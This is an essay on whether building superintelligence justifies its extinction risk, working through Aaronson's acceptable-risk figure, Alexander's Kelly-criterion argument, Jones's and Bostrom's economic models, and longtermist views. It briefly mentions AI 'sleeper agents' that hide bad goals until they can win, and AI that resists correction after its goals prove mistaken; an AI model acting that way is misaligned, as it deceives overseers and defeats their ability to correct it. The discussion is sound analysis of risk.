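# Is it worth gambling civilization's survival on AI's potential upside?

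## Stating the bet: Aaronson's acceptable risk and Alexander's Kelly argument

Many AI researchers think advanced AI could make humanity far richer, cure most diseases and answer scientific questions that have been open for centuries. Many of them also think it could kill everyone. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Philosophers call human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, an existential catastrophe.

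Anyone who builds superintelligence while conceding some chance of existential catastrophe is making a bet with civilization as the stake. Some people in the industry also describe it this way. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Whether the bet is worth taking depends on the odds, the prize and, less obviously, the rule a person uses to decide how much to stake. Two bloggers, Scott Aaronson and Scott Alexander, disagreed about that rule in early 2023.

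### The break-even risk

The standard rule is to maximize expected utility: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Let p be the probability that building superintelligence leads to extinction. Give extinction the value zero, call the value of declining the bet V0, and call the value of success V1. Building then has an expected utility of (1 − p) × V1, against V0 for declining, so building comes out ahead when

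p < 1 − V0/V1

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest probability of extinction at which the bet is still worth taking. This is 50% if success would be twice as good as declining, and 90% if it would be ten times as good. A result of 90% is a reason to question either the rule or the estimate of "ten times".

Assigning extinction a value of zero sets the starting point of the scale and doesn't imply that extinction would be a minor loss. V0 and V1 measure how much better than extinction each future would be, so the worse it would be to lose the present world, the larger V0 is. V0 should also account for nuclear war and the other dangers that a world without superintelligence would still face. The formula includes only one bad outcome, however, and that simplification matters. A future in which people survive under a permanent tyranny would need its own term, with a value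 somewhat above zero or, on a grim enough view, below it.

### Aaronson's two 2 percents

In February 2023, Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was spending a year at OpenAI working on safety measures such as watermarks for machine-written text. That month, in the blog post *Should GPT exist?*, he answered people who wanted OpenAI's language models shut down. He imagined a later model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), produce the true quantum theory of gravity and explain why anything exists at all. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

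With a break-even risk of 0.02, the formula gives a V1/V0 of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Someone who would accept a 2% risk and no more therefore thinks a world with all the answers is only about 2% better than a world without them. That same risk has an expected toll of about 160 million of today's eight billion people, before counting anyone not yet born. Which of these two descriptions a reader finds more natural probably predicts what the reader thinks of Aaronson. The Faust parameter covers only the risk someone would accept for knowledge, so someone who also wanted the wealth and the cures could consistently accept more.

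Aaronson's 0.02 was the highest risk he would accept, though many readers took it for his forecast. He gave a forecast a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought the risk was "merely" 2%. Aaronson pointed out that he had never said so. He then gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central role in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead with AI research, with "extreme caution, but proceeding".

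Unlike the first argument, this second one does not depend on the Faust parameter. If AI is as likely to rescue humanity as to destroy it, the two chances roughly cancel, so building it has almost no net effect on the odds of survival, and any benefit is enough to justify going ahead. This reasoning requires two small probabilities to be nearly equal, and no one can measure either of them. If the chance of destruction were 10% and the chance of rescue stayed the same, the conclusion would flip.

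Aaronson called curiosity a central part of why he wants to proceed. Even before the recent advances in AI, he had also put the chance of existential catastrophe this century from nuclear war, runaway climate change or ecological collapse far above 2%, and he wanted to see whether AI could help. The reason that bears most directly on his low p is his doubt about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson grants that such a mind is possible, but he argues that education has tended to improve people's goals along with their abilities, and he expects separating the two to take some effort. He calls this weaker belief the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

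That is a fair reason not to be certain of doom, but it is hard to see how it justifies a probability as low as 2%. The evidence comes from humans, who share a biology and mostly have similar childhoods, and Aaronson conceded that any attempt to justify his figure might end in "made-up numbers". In the second comment under *Should GPT exist?*, a reader argued that nobody could reasonably put the probability of AI doom below about 0.3, so Aaronson, with a Faust parameter of 0.02, ought to oppose the whole enterprise.

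Other people's estimates from the time were higher too. Alexander, a psychiatrist, collected several of them in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) and added his own estimate of around 33%. The last column below shows the result of applying the break-even formula to each.

| Source of estimate | Risk of extinction from AI | How many times better than declining success must be |
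|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | 1.02 |
| Median machine learning researcher in a survey | 5–10% | 1.05–1.11 |
| Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher | 10–20% | 1.11–1.25 |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% | about 1.5 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | over 90% | over 10 |

If the acceptable risk is capped at 2%, everyone in the table except Aaronson would have to turn down the bet. Yet the prize needed to justify it is small for everyone except Yudkowsky. At Alexander's 33%, success has to be only 1.5 times as good as declining, and plenty of people expect more than that from an end to disease and poverty. More recent estimates do not change these results much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI causing extinction within a decade, according to Franzen. Anyone who thinks a one-in-three chance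 of killing everybody is obviously too much must therefore either doubt the size of the prize or reject the rule, which Alexander's argument challenges.

Aaronson's views have changed a lot since then. In April 2023, in *Quips are what I've got*, he wrote that he had no belief system for deciding whether to pause AI. In 2025 he read a draft of a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. In his post about it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he was less confident of doom than they were and still doubted orthogonality, but he called on governments to be more cautious. In September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization and that he himself had been wrong. He did not give a new percentage.

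Part of Faust's prize has already arrived. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, long seen as a warm-up for the P≠NP problem, soon after its proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. This weakens the case for going further, at least if knowledge is the prize. Humanity has these answers whether it stops now or carries on, so they raise V0, which narrows the gap between V0 and V1 and lowers the break-even risk for the next step. Aaronson has also begun to doubt the prize. In an August 2026 post, he asked whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if it meant the end of mathematics as a human practice.

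### Nuclear power and the unlimited downside

*Should GPT exist?* also compared opposition to AI with opposition to nuclear power, and Alexander replied to this argument. In the 1970s and 1980s, Aaronson wrote, activists felt sure they were saving the world by fighting nuclear power. They tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, so the world burned more fossil fuel instead, leading to the climate change we now have. He argued that their certainty was badly misplaced, and that people who want to shut down AI may be making the same mistake.

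Alexander answered in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He largely accepted the history and added other cases, such as the housing shortages that came from reviewing every new building for possible harms. He wrote that technology in general is a great bet, but he gave two reasons for treating AI differently. First, other technologies fail in limited ways, so people can learn from a bad reactor that ruins a region and build a better one, but the damage from a superintelligence that wants humans gone has no such limit. Second, a sensible gambler never bets everything, even on a great bet, and pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting 100%.

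Some readers disputed the history, and one blamed nuclear power's decline more on the economics of deregulated electricity markets than on the protesters. A stronger objection was that the anti-nuclear activists probably also believed their danger was unlimited, and gave it odds much like Alexander's for AI. If so, the general lesson about scary technologies does not settle whether the fear of AI is correct. That seems right, but it counts equally against Aaronson, since the activists' error about reactors is then no evidence about superintelligence.

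### The casino

The second reason rests on the Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated bets that John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Alexander explained it with a casino that offers even money on a bet you win 75% of the time. If you start with $1,000, how much should you stake on each round?

Suppose you stake everything, five times running. You have a 24% chance (0.75 to the fifth power) of winning all five and leaving with $32,000, which makes your average result $7,594. No other strategy has a higher average. You also have a 76% chance of leaving with nothing. Timid play has the opposite fault. With a stake of $1 a round you gain 50 cents a round on average, so after five rounds you expect $1,002.50. (Alexander's essay has $1,008, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

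Kelly's solution is to stake a fixed fraction f of whatever you currently have, and to choose the f that makes your money grow fastest in the long run. Let p now stand for the chance of winning, and b for the profit on each dollar staked when you win. A win multiplies your wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the multiplications pile up, the long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

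g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth peaks where the slope of g is zero, that is, where pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

In the casino, p is 0.75 and b is 1, so f is one half. Betting half your money each round leaves you with an average of $3,052 after five rounds, compared with $7,594 if you bet everything each time. But the most likely result, four wins and a loss, leaves you with $2,531, and even five straight losses leave you $31 to bet with. You still have a 37% chance of finishing below $1,000.

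As the payoff b rises towards infinity, the term (1 − p)/b approaches zero and f approaches p, so even an infinite payoff justifies staking only the fraction p. This rebuts one reply that readers made to Alexander, that an all-in bet might be wise if AI's returns were nearly infinite. With Aaronson's 2% risk and an infinite prize, a Kelly bettor would still hold back 2% of the bankroll, but civilization has no way to set aside 2% of itself.

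### From the casino to civilization

Alexander argues that the Kelly rule applies to civilization because civilization keeps gambling. If it takes ten 50-50 bets on its own survival, its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024. That figure depends entirely on the 50-50 odds, which Alexander assumed for the example. With a 10% risk on each bet, the chance of surviving all ten is 35%. With a 2% risk it is 82%, which many people would accept. With Alexander's own estimate of a 33% risk, it is a little under 2%. Still, small risks add up if civilization keeps accepting them. After 35 gambles at Aaronson's 2%, the chance of having survived is just under 50%.

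An expected-utility maximizer can still prefer ten such bets to one, however unlikely survival becomes, if each bet multiplies the value of the world by enough to cover its risk. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, repeated plays of a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of losing it. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. The risk in each round is below the 50% break-even point, but after ten rounds there is only about one chance in 840 that anybody is alive.

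Most people recoil from that, but Kelly's rule does less to justify their reaction than it seems to. As several of Astral Codex Ten's readers pointed out, the Kelly stake maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same as the last. (The economist Charles Jones uses logarithmic utility in one version of his model of the AI bet.) Alexander had asked his readers to suppose that every extra dollar was worth the same to them, and for such a person betting everything each round is correct. Defenders of Kelly reply that over enough rounds his bettor will almost surely end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction. The economist Paul Samuelson spent years objecting to the inference that this makes Kelly's stake the right one. A strategy that almost surely finishes ahead can still be wrong for a person who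 cares enough about the rare cases where another strategy finishes far ahead of it.

A reader argued that Kelly's rule favours AI research because AI is a series of bets rather than a single one. Stockfish, the chess program, was one bet and ChatGPT was another. Civilization can do some research, see how it goes, and stake more if it goes well. This was a good answer for the AI of 2023, but it fails once a single project could kill everyone, because that project is an all-in bet however many harmless ones came before it. Success with small bets is also weak evidence about the large one if AI "sleeper agents" are possible. These systems, which Alexander lists among his reasons for pessimism, have bad goals but behave well until they are in a position to win.

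Another reader argued that refusing a technology outright is the real 100% bet, since research can be done in degrees. A permanent refusal might forfeit most of what humanity could become. But unlike extinction, a decision to refuse this year can be reversed the next.

What troubles the analogy most, to my mind the reader's mind should be on this, is the treatment of ruin.

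## Valuing the gains: Jones's model of growth, longer lives and extinction risk

Kelly's rule scores wealth by its logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Ruin therefore counts as minus infinity, and no gain can justify even a tiny chance of it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the same logarithm in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), but in one of his examples the best choice carries a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

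The two disagree because Jones, like the break-even formula, gives death a value of zero and life a finite positive value, so a large enough gain can outweigh a risk of extinction. A finite value seems right for individuals, since someone who thought their own death infinitely bad would never cross a road. It is less obvious that the same value applies when everyone dies together.

### How long to run the AI

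In Jones's first model, society has an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs. By comparison, growth in the United States has averaged about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, there is also a probability δ that everyone dies. If society switches the AI off before that happens, the growth and the danger both end, and people keep the living standard they have reached. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

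One more year of running buys growth of g and costs a probability δ of losing everyone's future. Society should therefore keep going until

v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. In the United States today v is about 6. Policymakers there value a life at around $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer v rises, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

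Suppose δ is 1%. Then g/δ is 10, and society should stop when v has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. So ln(c) has to reach 4, which requires consumption to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years with a 1% risk of extinction each year is about 67%.

The expected gain from this gamble is small. Utility is 6 today and would be 10 at the end, so a 67% chance of survival gives an expected value of 6.7, only 12% better than never switching the AI on. Stopping after 20 years would give about 6.55, nearly four-fifths of the gain, with an 18% risk of extinction.

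If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up", so the model doesn't help us decide which side of the line we are on.

The answer also depends on risk aversion, γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones writes utility as ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with the constant ū chosen so that v is 6 today. Log utility is the special case where γ is 1. If γ is 2, utility becomes 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make a person only a sixth better off than the average American is now. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

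### A single risk up front

Jones's second model doesn't require a guess for δ. In it, society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and all the extinction risk comes on the day of adoption. Jones adds up everyone's utility over time, with and without AI, and finds the risk at which the two totals are equal. This is the same break-even formula, with V0 and V1 calculated from assumptions about growth and death rates.

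Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or jumps straight to infinity (a "singularity"). AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. Jones gives cutoffs for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. The row for γ = 1.5 below applies his formula to a value that Growiec and Prettner (2025) regard as realistic in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

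| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 33.7% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

These figures follow the 2023 working paper, which Jones published as an article, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. His October 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3 without longer lives, which is consistent with the table's 1.9% but not its 4.9%.

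The 7.1% is easy to work out by hand. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the formula reduces to

cutoff = 1/(1 + v) × 1/(1 + g₀/r) = 1/7 × 1/2

Here g₀ is ordinary growth of 2%, and r is the rate at which future utility shrinks, also 2% (1% for discounting, after allowing for births, and 1% for deaths). The first factor is the gap between today's utility of 6 and the ceiling of 7, as a share of the ceiling. The second factor is a half because ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway. Infinite riches therefore justify an extinction risk of up to one in fourteen, and 10% growth justifies most of that risk.

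Longer life is worth much more than extra wealth because it adds whole years of utility, while wealth only raises each year's utility towards a ceiling. Jones describes deaths from disease and deaths from AI as being "in the same units". At a discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1%, a person's expected future is worth 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises that to 67. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, longer life justifies a 25% risk of extinction even if incomes don't rise, which is why the second and fourth columns never fall below 25%.

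This comparison favors AI too much in one respect, because it keeps the death rate without AI at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine achieved half of the improvement without AI, the 29% cutoff would fall to about 18%.

On the other hand, the ceiling on utility may be too low. Tom Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that an infinitely rich person today can buy medicines and machines that no fortune could have bought a thousand years ago, so new inventions may raise the ceiling. If AI doubled the ceiling, the cutoff would rise from 7.1% to 54%. Jones's model also counts the knowledge that tempted Aaronson only if it makes people richer or helps them live longer.

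So the value of the gains depends mainly on whether AI will deliver more of what rich people already have or things they can't buy at any price, of which long life is the clearest example. When γ is 2 or 3, the 10–20% risk that Paul Christiano expects is acceptable only if AI lengthens lives, and Alexander's 33% is too high even then.

### Safety work, delay and the world without AI

Both models leave out anything people might do to make AI safer, and Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen. One of Houlden's two additions to the first model is ordinary 2% growth after the AI is switched off, so stopping sacrifices less. With γ near 1 and δ at 1%, this shortens the best run from 37 years to 15 and lowers the accepted risk from 31% to 14%.

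The other is a pause before the AI starts, during which safety research lowers δ. Houlden assumed 30% growth and found that a six-month pause was worthwhile only when γ was low and either the future was given a lot of weight or the pause cut the yearly risk by a tenth. In the other cases, the loss from delay outweighed the gain in safety. A second exercise, in which society chose the length of the pause, also seemed to favour pausing in only a few cases. But in August 2025 Houlden reported that the code for that exercise had wrongly returned local optima. In the corrected version, pausing is optimal in more cases, so the original table is not reliable evidence against pausing.

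How much a pause achieves depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that pauses development, puts all its computing power into safety research, and then resumes. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The fall to 8% requires safety research to reach a minimum level of productivity, and Gan took the 75% from a forecasting group's judgment.

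If AI is coming anyway, the useful question is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, again values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones supposes that AI brings a 1% extinction risk over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up roughly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

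Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These figures exclude the value of future generations. Their main weakness is that Jones has no data on how much spending reduces the risk. Even so, his case doesn't depend on the 15.8% figure, since he considers spending a third of one percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, easy to justify.

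In Jones's models, a world without AI faces no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, halting technological progress is not safe. Faster progress can bring solutions sooner and make people rich enough to pay for safety, so it may lower the total risk. Growiec and Prettner reply that the other dangers are orders of magnitude smaller than the danger from AI. That is probably true of asteroids and supervolcanoes, but less clearly true of engineered pandemics, which AI could either prevent or help to cause.

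The assumed 10% growth is also doubtful. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones himself argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over nearly every task in a chain, while one superhuman skill, such as hacking, may be enough to do great harm. The danger could therefore arrive well before the wealth, which would make the gamble worse than either of his models implies.

No single careful planner makes the decision. Jones suggests in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Competition can also push cautious people to gamble. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race to build human-level AI even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

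### What a life is worth

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question as Jones and get a far more cautious answer. With γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and AI that raises growth to 30% a year, they calculate that the highest acceptable immediate extinction risk is 0.28%. Jones's formula gives about 16% for the same case. (One passage of Growiec and Prettner's paper misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.)

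The gap comes almost entirely from the value placed on life. Jones fits his utility function to the $10 million figure, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. At $40,000 of consumption a year, that values one year of life at $17 million, whereas US agencies value all of a person's remaining years at about $10 million. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out the bet.

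Growiec and Prettner's willingness-to-pay result is more robust. With logarithmic utility, they find that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. These sacrifices are less extreme than they seem if the economy grows at 30% a year, because losing 87.5% of consumption then sets people back only about seven years.

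They also consider dangers that Jones leaves out. An AI might start with good goals and later resist correction when those goals turn out to be mistaken, so extinction could come decades after humans hand over control. In their main case, certain extinction is acceptable only if it comes at least 196 years later. With logarithmic utility, the minimum falls to 42 years, within the lifetime of most children now alive. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to distrust combining logarithmic utility with a 3% discount rate.

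The value Jones places on life has problems at both ends of the income scale. With γ at 2, someone on half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would switch on the AI in the first model even at a yearly risk of 3%. That is reasonable, since poor people have more to gain from growth. But at about $5,700 a year the same formula gives being alive a value of zero, and billions of people who live on less than that plainly want to go on living. In rich countries, the $10 million figure reflects how people trade money against small risks, such as those of a slightly more dangerous job, so it is little guide to what they would want in exchange for a one-in-four chance of death.

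Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and that this view could lower his cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner offer a reason for that view: people can have children to offset individual deaths, but nobody is left to do so after extinction.

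Population growth can also raise the acceptable risk. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) assumed that AI would double population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and the acceptable risk rose to 52%. Applying a Kelly-style logarithm to the number of people lowered it to 36%, and a more cautious function lowered it to 8%.

If we value extinction as far below zero as the world without AI is above it, the cutoff falls. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, it drops from 29% to 17% if AI halves the death rate, and from 4.9% to 2.5% if it doesn't. Whether extinction deserves such a penalty, or a much larger one, depends mostly on whether the loss includes people who would never be born.

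## Deciding whose lives count: people alive now or future generations too

On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion of them. Longtermists think effects on future generations matter greatly and often decide what we should do, so for them the worst thing about extinction is that nobody comes afterwards. Given the same technology and the same odds, the first view can favour launching it despite a 97% chance of killing everybody, while the second can favour waiting until the risk is below 1%.

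### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, makes the most detailed person-affecting case. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes it as a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He thinks we are more like a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades.

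Suppose the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk p below 97%. This is the break-even formula again, with years of life as the measure of value. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

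Bostrom rightly warns against reading the 97% as an acceptable risk, since it means trading 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Some of his later versions therefore give extra years a diminishing value, using a risk-aversion value of 0.26 from health economics. This is a mild correction, since someone with that value would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years.

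### How long to wait

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at 2.5% a year (one in 40). Another year of waiting improves the odds at launch, but some people don't live to see it. Solving the model, the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

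Here m₀ is the death rate before launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and k is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). It is better to wait if the risk is above p* and to launch if it is below. The waiting times in this table are Bostrom's, and the second column comes from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | p* | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
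|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, waiting buys little safety and people die in the meantime, so p* is high and the risk may already be below it. When progress is fast, p* is low, but the risk soon falls to that level. Long waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, as the 50% column shows.

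Discounting the future gives less weight to the later years of a 1,400-year life, which usually makes it better to wait longer before launching AI. With a discount rate of 3%, a 50% starting risk and progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again.

The formula also favors an earlier launch for people with fewer years left to live. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years does best with a launch at 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

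Bostrom advises pausing late partly because he assumes that safety research goes fastest once human-level AI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with its own safety. In his main schedule, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If human-level AI is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could also choose how quickly to get there, the best plan would be to reach human-level AI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

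The length of these pauses depends heavily on the schedule Bostrom assumed. Waits of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in his tables because he assumed that progress slows at those points. His general point, that a month spent testing the actual system is worth more than a month spent guessing about it, seems right. But nobody knows how long the burst of progress would last, or whether the people in charge would act on a failed test, which he says is crucial.

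### What a year's delay costs

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, focus their case on the deaths they say delay would cause. In his 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and called deaths that the unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives AI could end. Matthew Barnett argues more carefully in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), which weighs the harm from delay against the extinction risk that delay would remove.

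At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, about 0.76% of humanity. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then result in the deaths of 0.76% of the people alive, so it would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. The threshold is lower in practice, because new treatments take years to reach everyone and some people would die anyway.

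The higher the starting risk, the smaller the share of it a year's delay has to remove to be worthwhile. That share is only about one-fortieth at Alexander's 33%, but more than a third at Aaronson's old figure of 2%.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Anyone who counts only existing lives should agree with him on both. Most real proposals fall between these two, and there his case depends on the empirical beliefs that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through wide use and repeated repair, not through pauses. He is right about the history, but people survived the failures of those technologies and could fix them, and nobody would survive an extinction to do the same.

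Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76%. He chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are far from old age, so it overstates how many would die during a short delay. With 0.76% in the formula and the risk falling by 10% a year, p* drops from 19% to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less once we allow for today's population getting older. Even if only people alive now count, much of the urgency in the simple timing model therefore comes from a rounded death rate.

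### The generations after us

Bostrom made the classic longtermist argument in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Every year that humanity puts off settling space, it loses a huge number of lives that would have been worth living. Yet he concluded that standard utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development, not its pace, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that time, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Toby Ord, another philosopher, argues for similar priorities in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks humanity should reach safety first and then take as long as it needs to decide what to do with the future.

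Ten million years is the longest delay that could be worthwhile, not a recommendation. The timing formula gives a more useful answer if we replace a person's yearly chance of dying with the background risk, which is the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war, ends humanity's prospects. If the background risk is 0.1%, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. With a background risk of 0.01%, it is 51 years. Even a longtermist should launch eventually, but most people now over 60 would probably be dead by then.

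The two views differ on delay because wealth and long life that arrive 30 years late would still benefit humanity, but would come too late for someone who is now 80. The longtermist argument for a pause is therefore strongest if the pause only delays these benefits. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists ways a pause could do more harm than that, such as a moratorium becoming a permanent ban, or the machinery for enforcing it pushing the world towards totalitarianism. If a pause cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of an equally bad permanent loss by two, a longtermist should oppose it. Nobody has good estimates of these dangers, and their size depends on what kind of pause governments could enforce.

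In Jones's second model, the highest extinction risk worth accepting also depends on how much future utility is discounted. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff is 7.1% if future utility is discounted by 2% a year, as he assumes. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the cutoff is 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the rate does. It falls because AI would only bring people to the model's maximum utility sooner, while extinction would also take away all the years after they would have reached it without AI.

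Longer lives can reverse this result. Halving a 1% death rate slows the yearly shrinkage by half a percentage point. If AI cuts the shrinkage from 0.55% a year to 0.05%, the cutoff is 91%. But if ordinary medicine would halve the death rate 20 years later anyway, the cutoff is about 10%.

Barnett has a different objection. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave a dead or barely habitable planet, but AI systems that did so could build a civilization of their own and settle the cosmos. He would still regard the deaths of eight billion people as an absolute disaster, but he doesn't think the far future would be lost with them.

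This argument works only if a civilization of AIs would be about as good, on average, as one descended from us. If there is an even chance that the AIs feel nothing, and no offsetting chance that their lives go better than ours would have, then half the expected value of the far future is at stake, which is still an astronomical amount. Barnett thinks it is a confusion to suppose that only biological beings can be conscious. He may be right, but conscious AIs could still fill the universe with lives not worth living.

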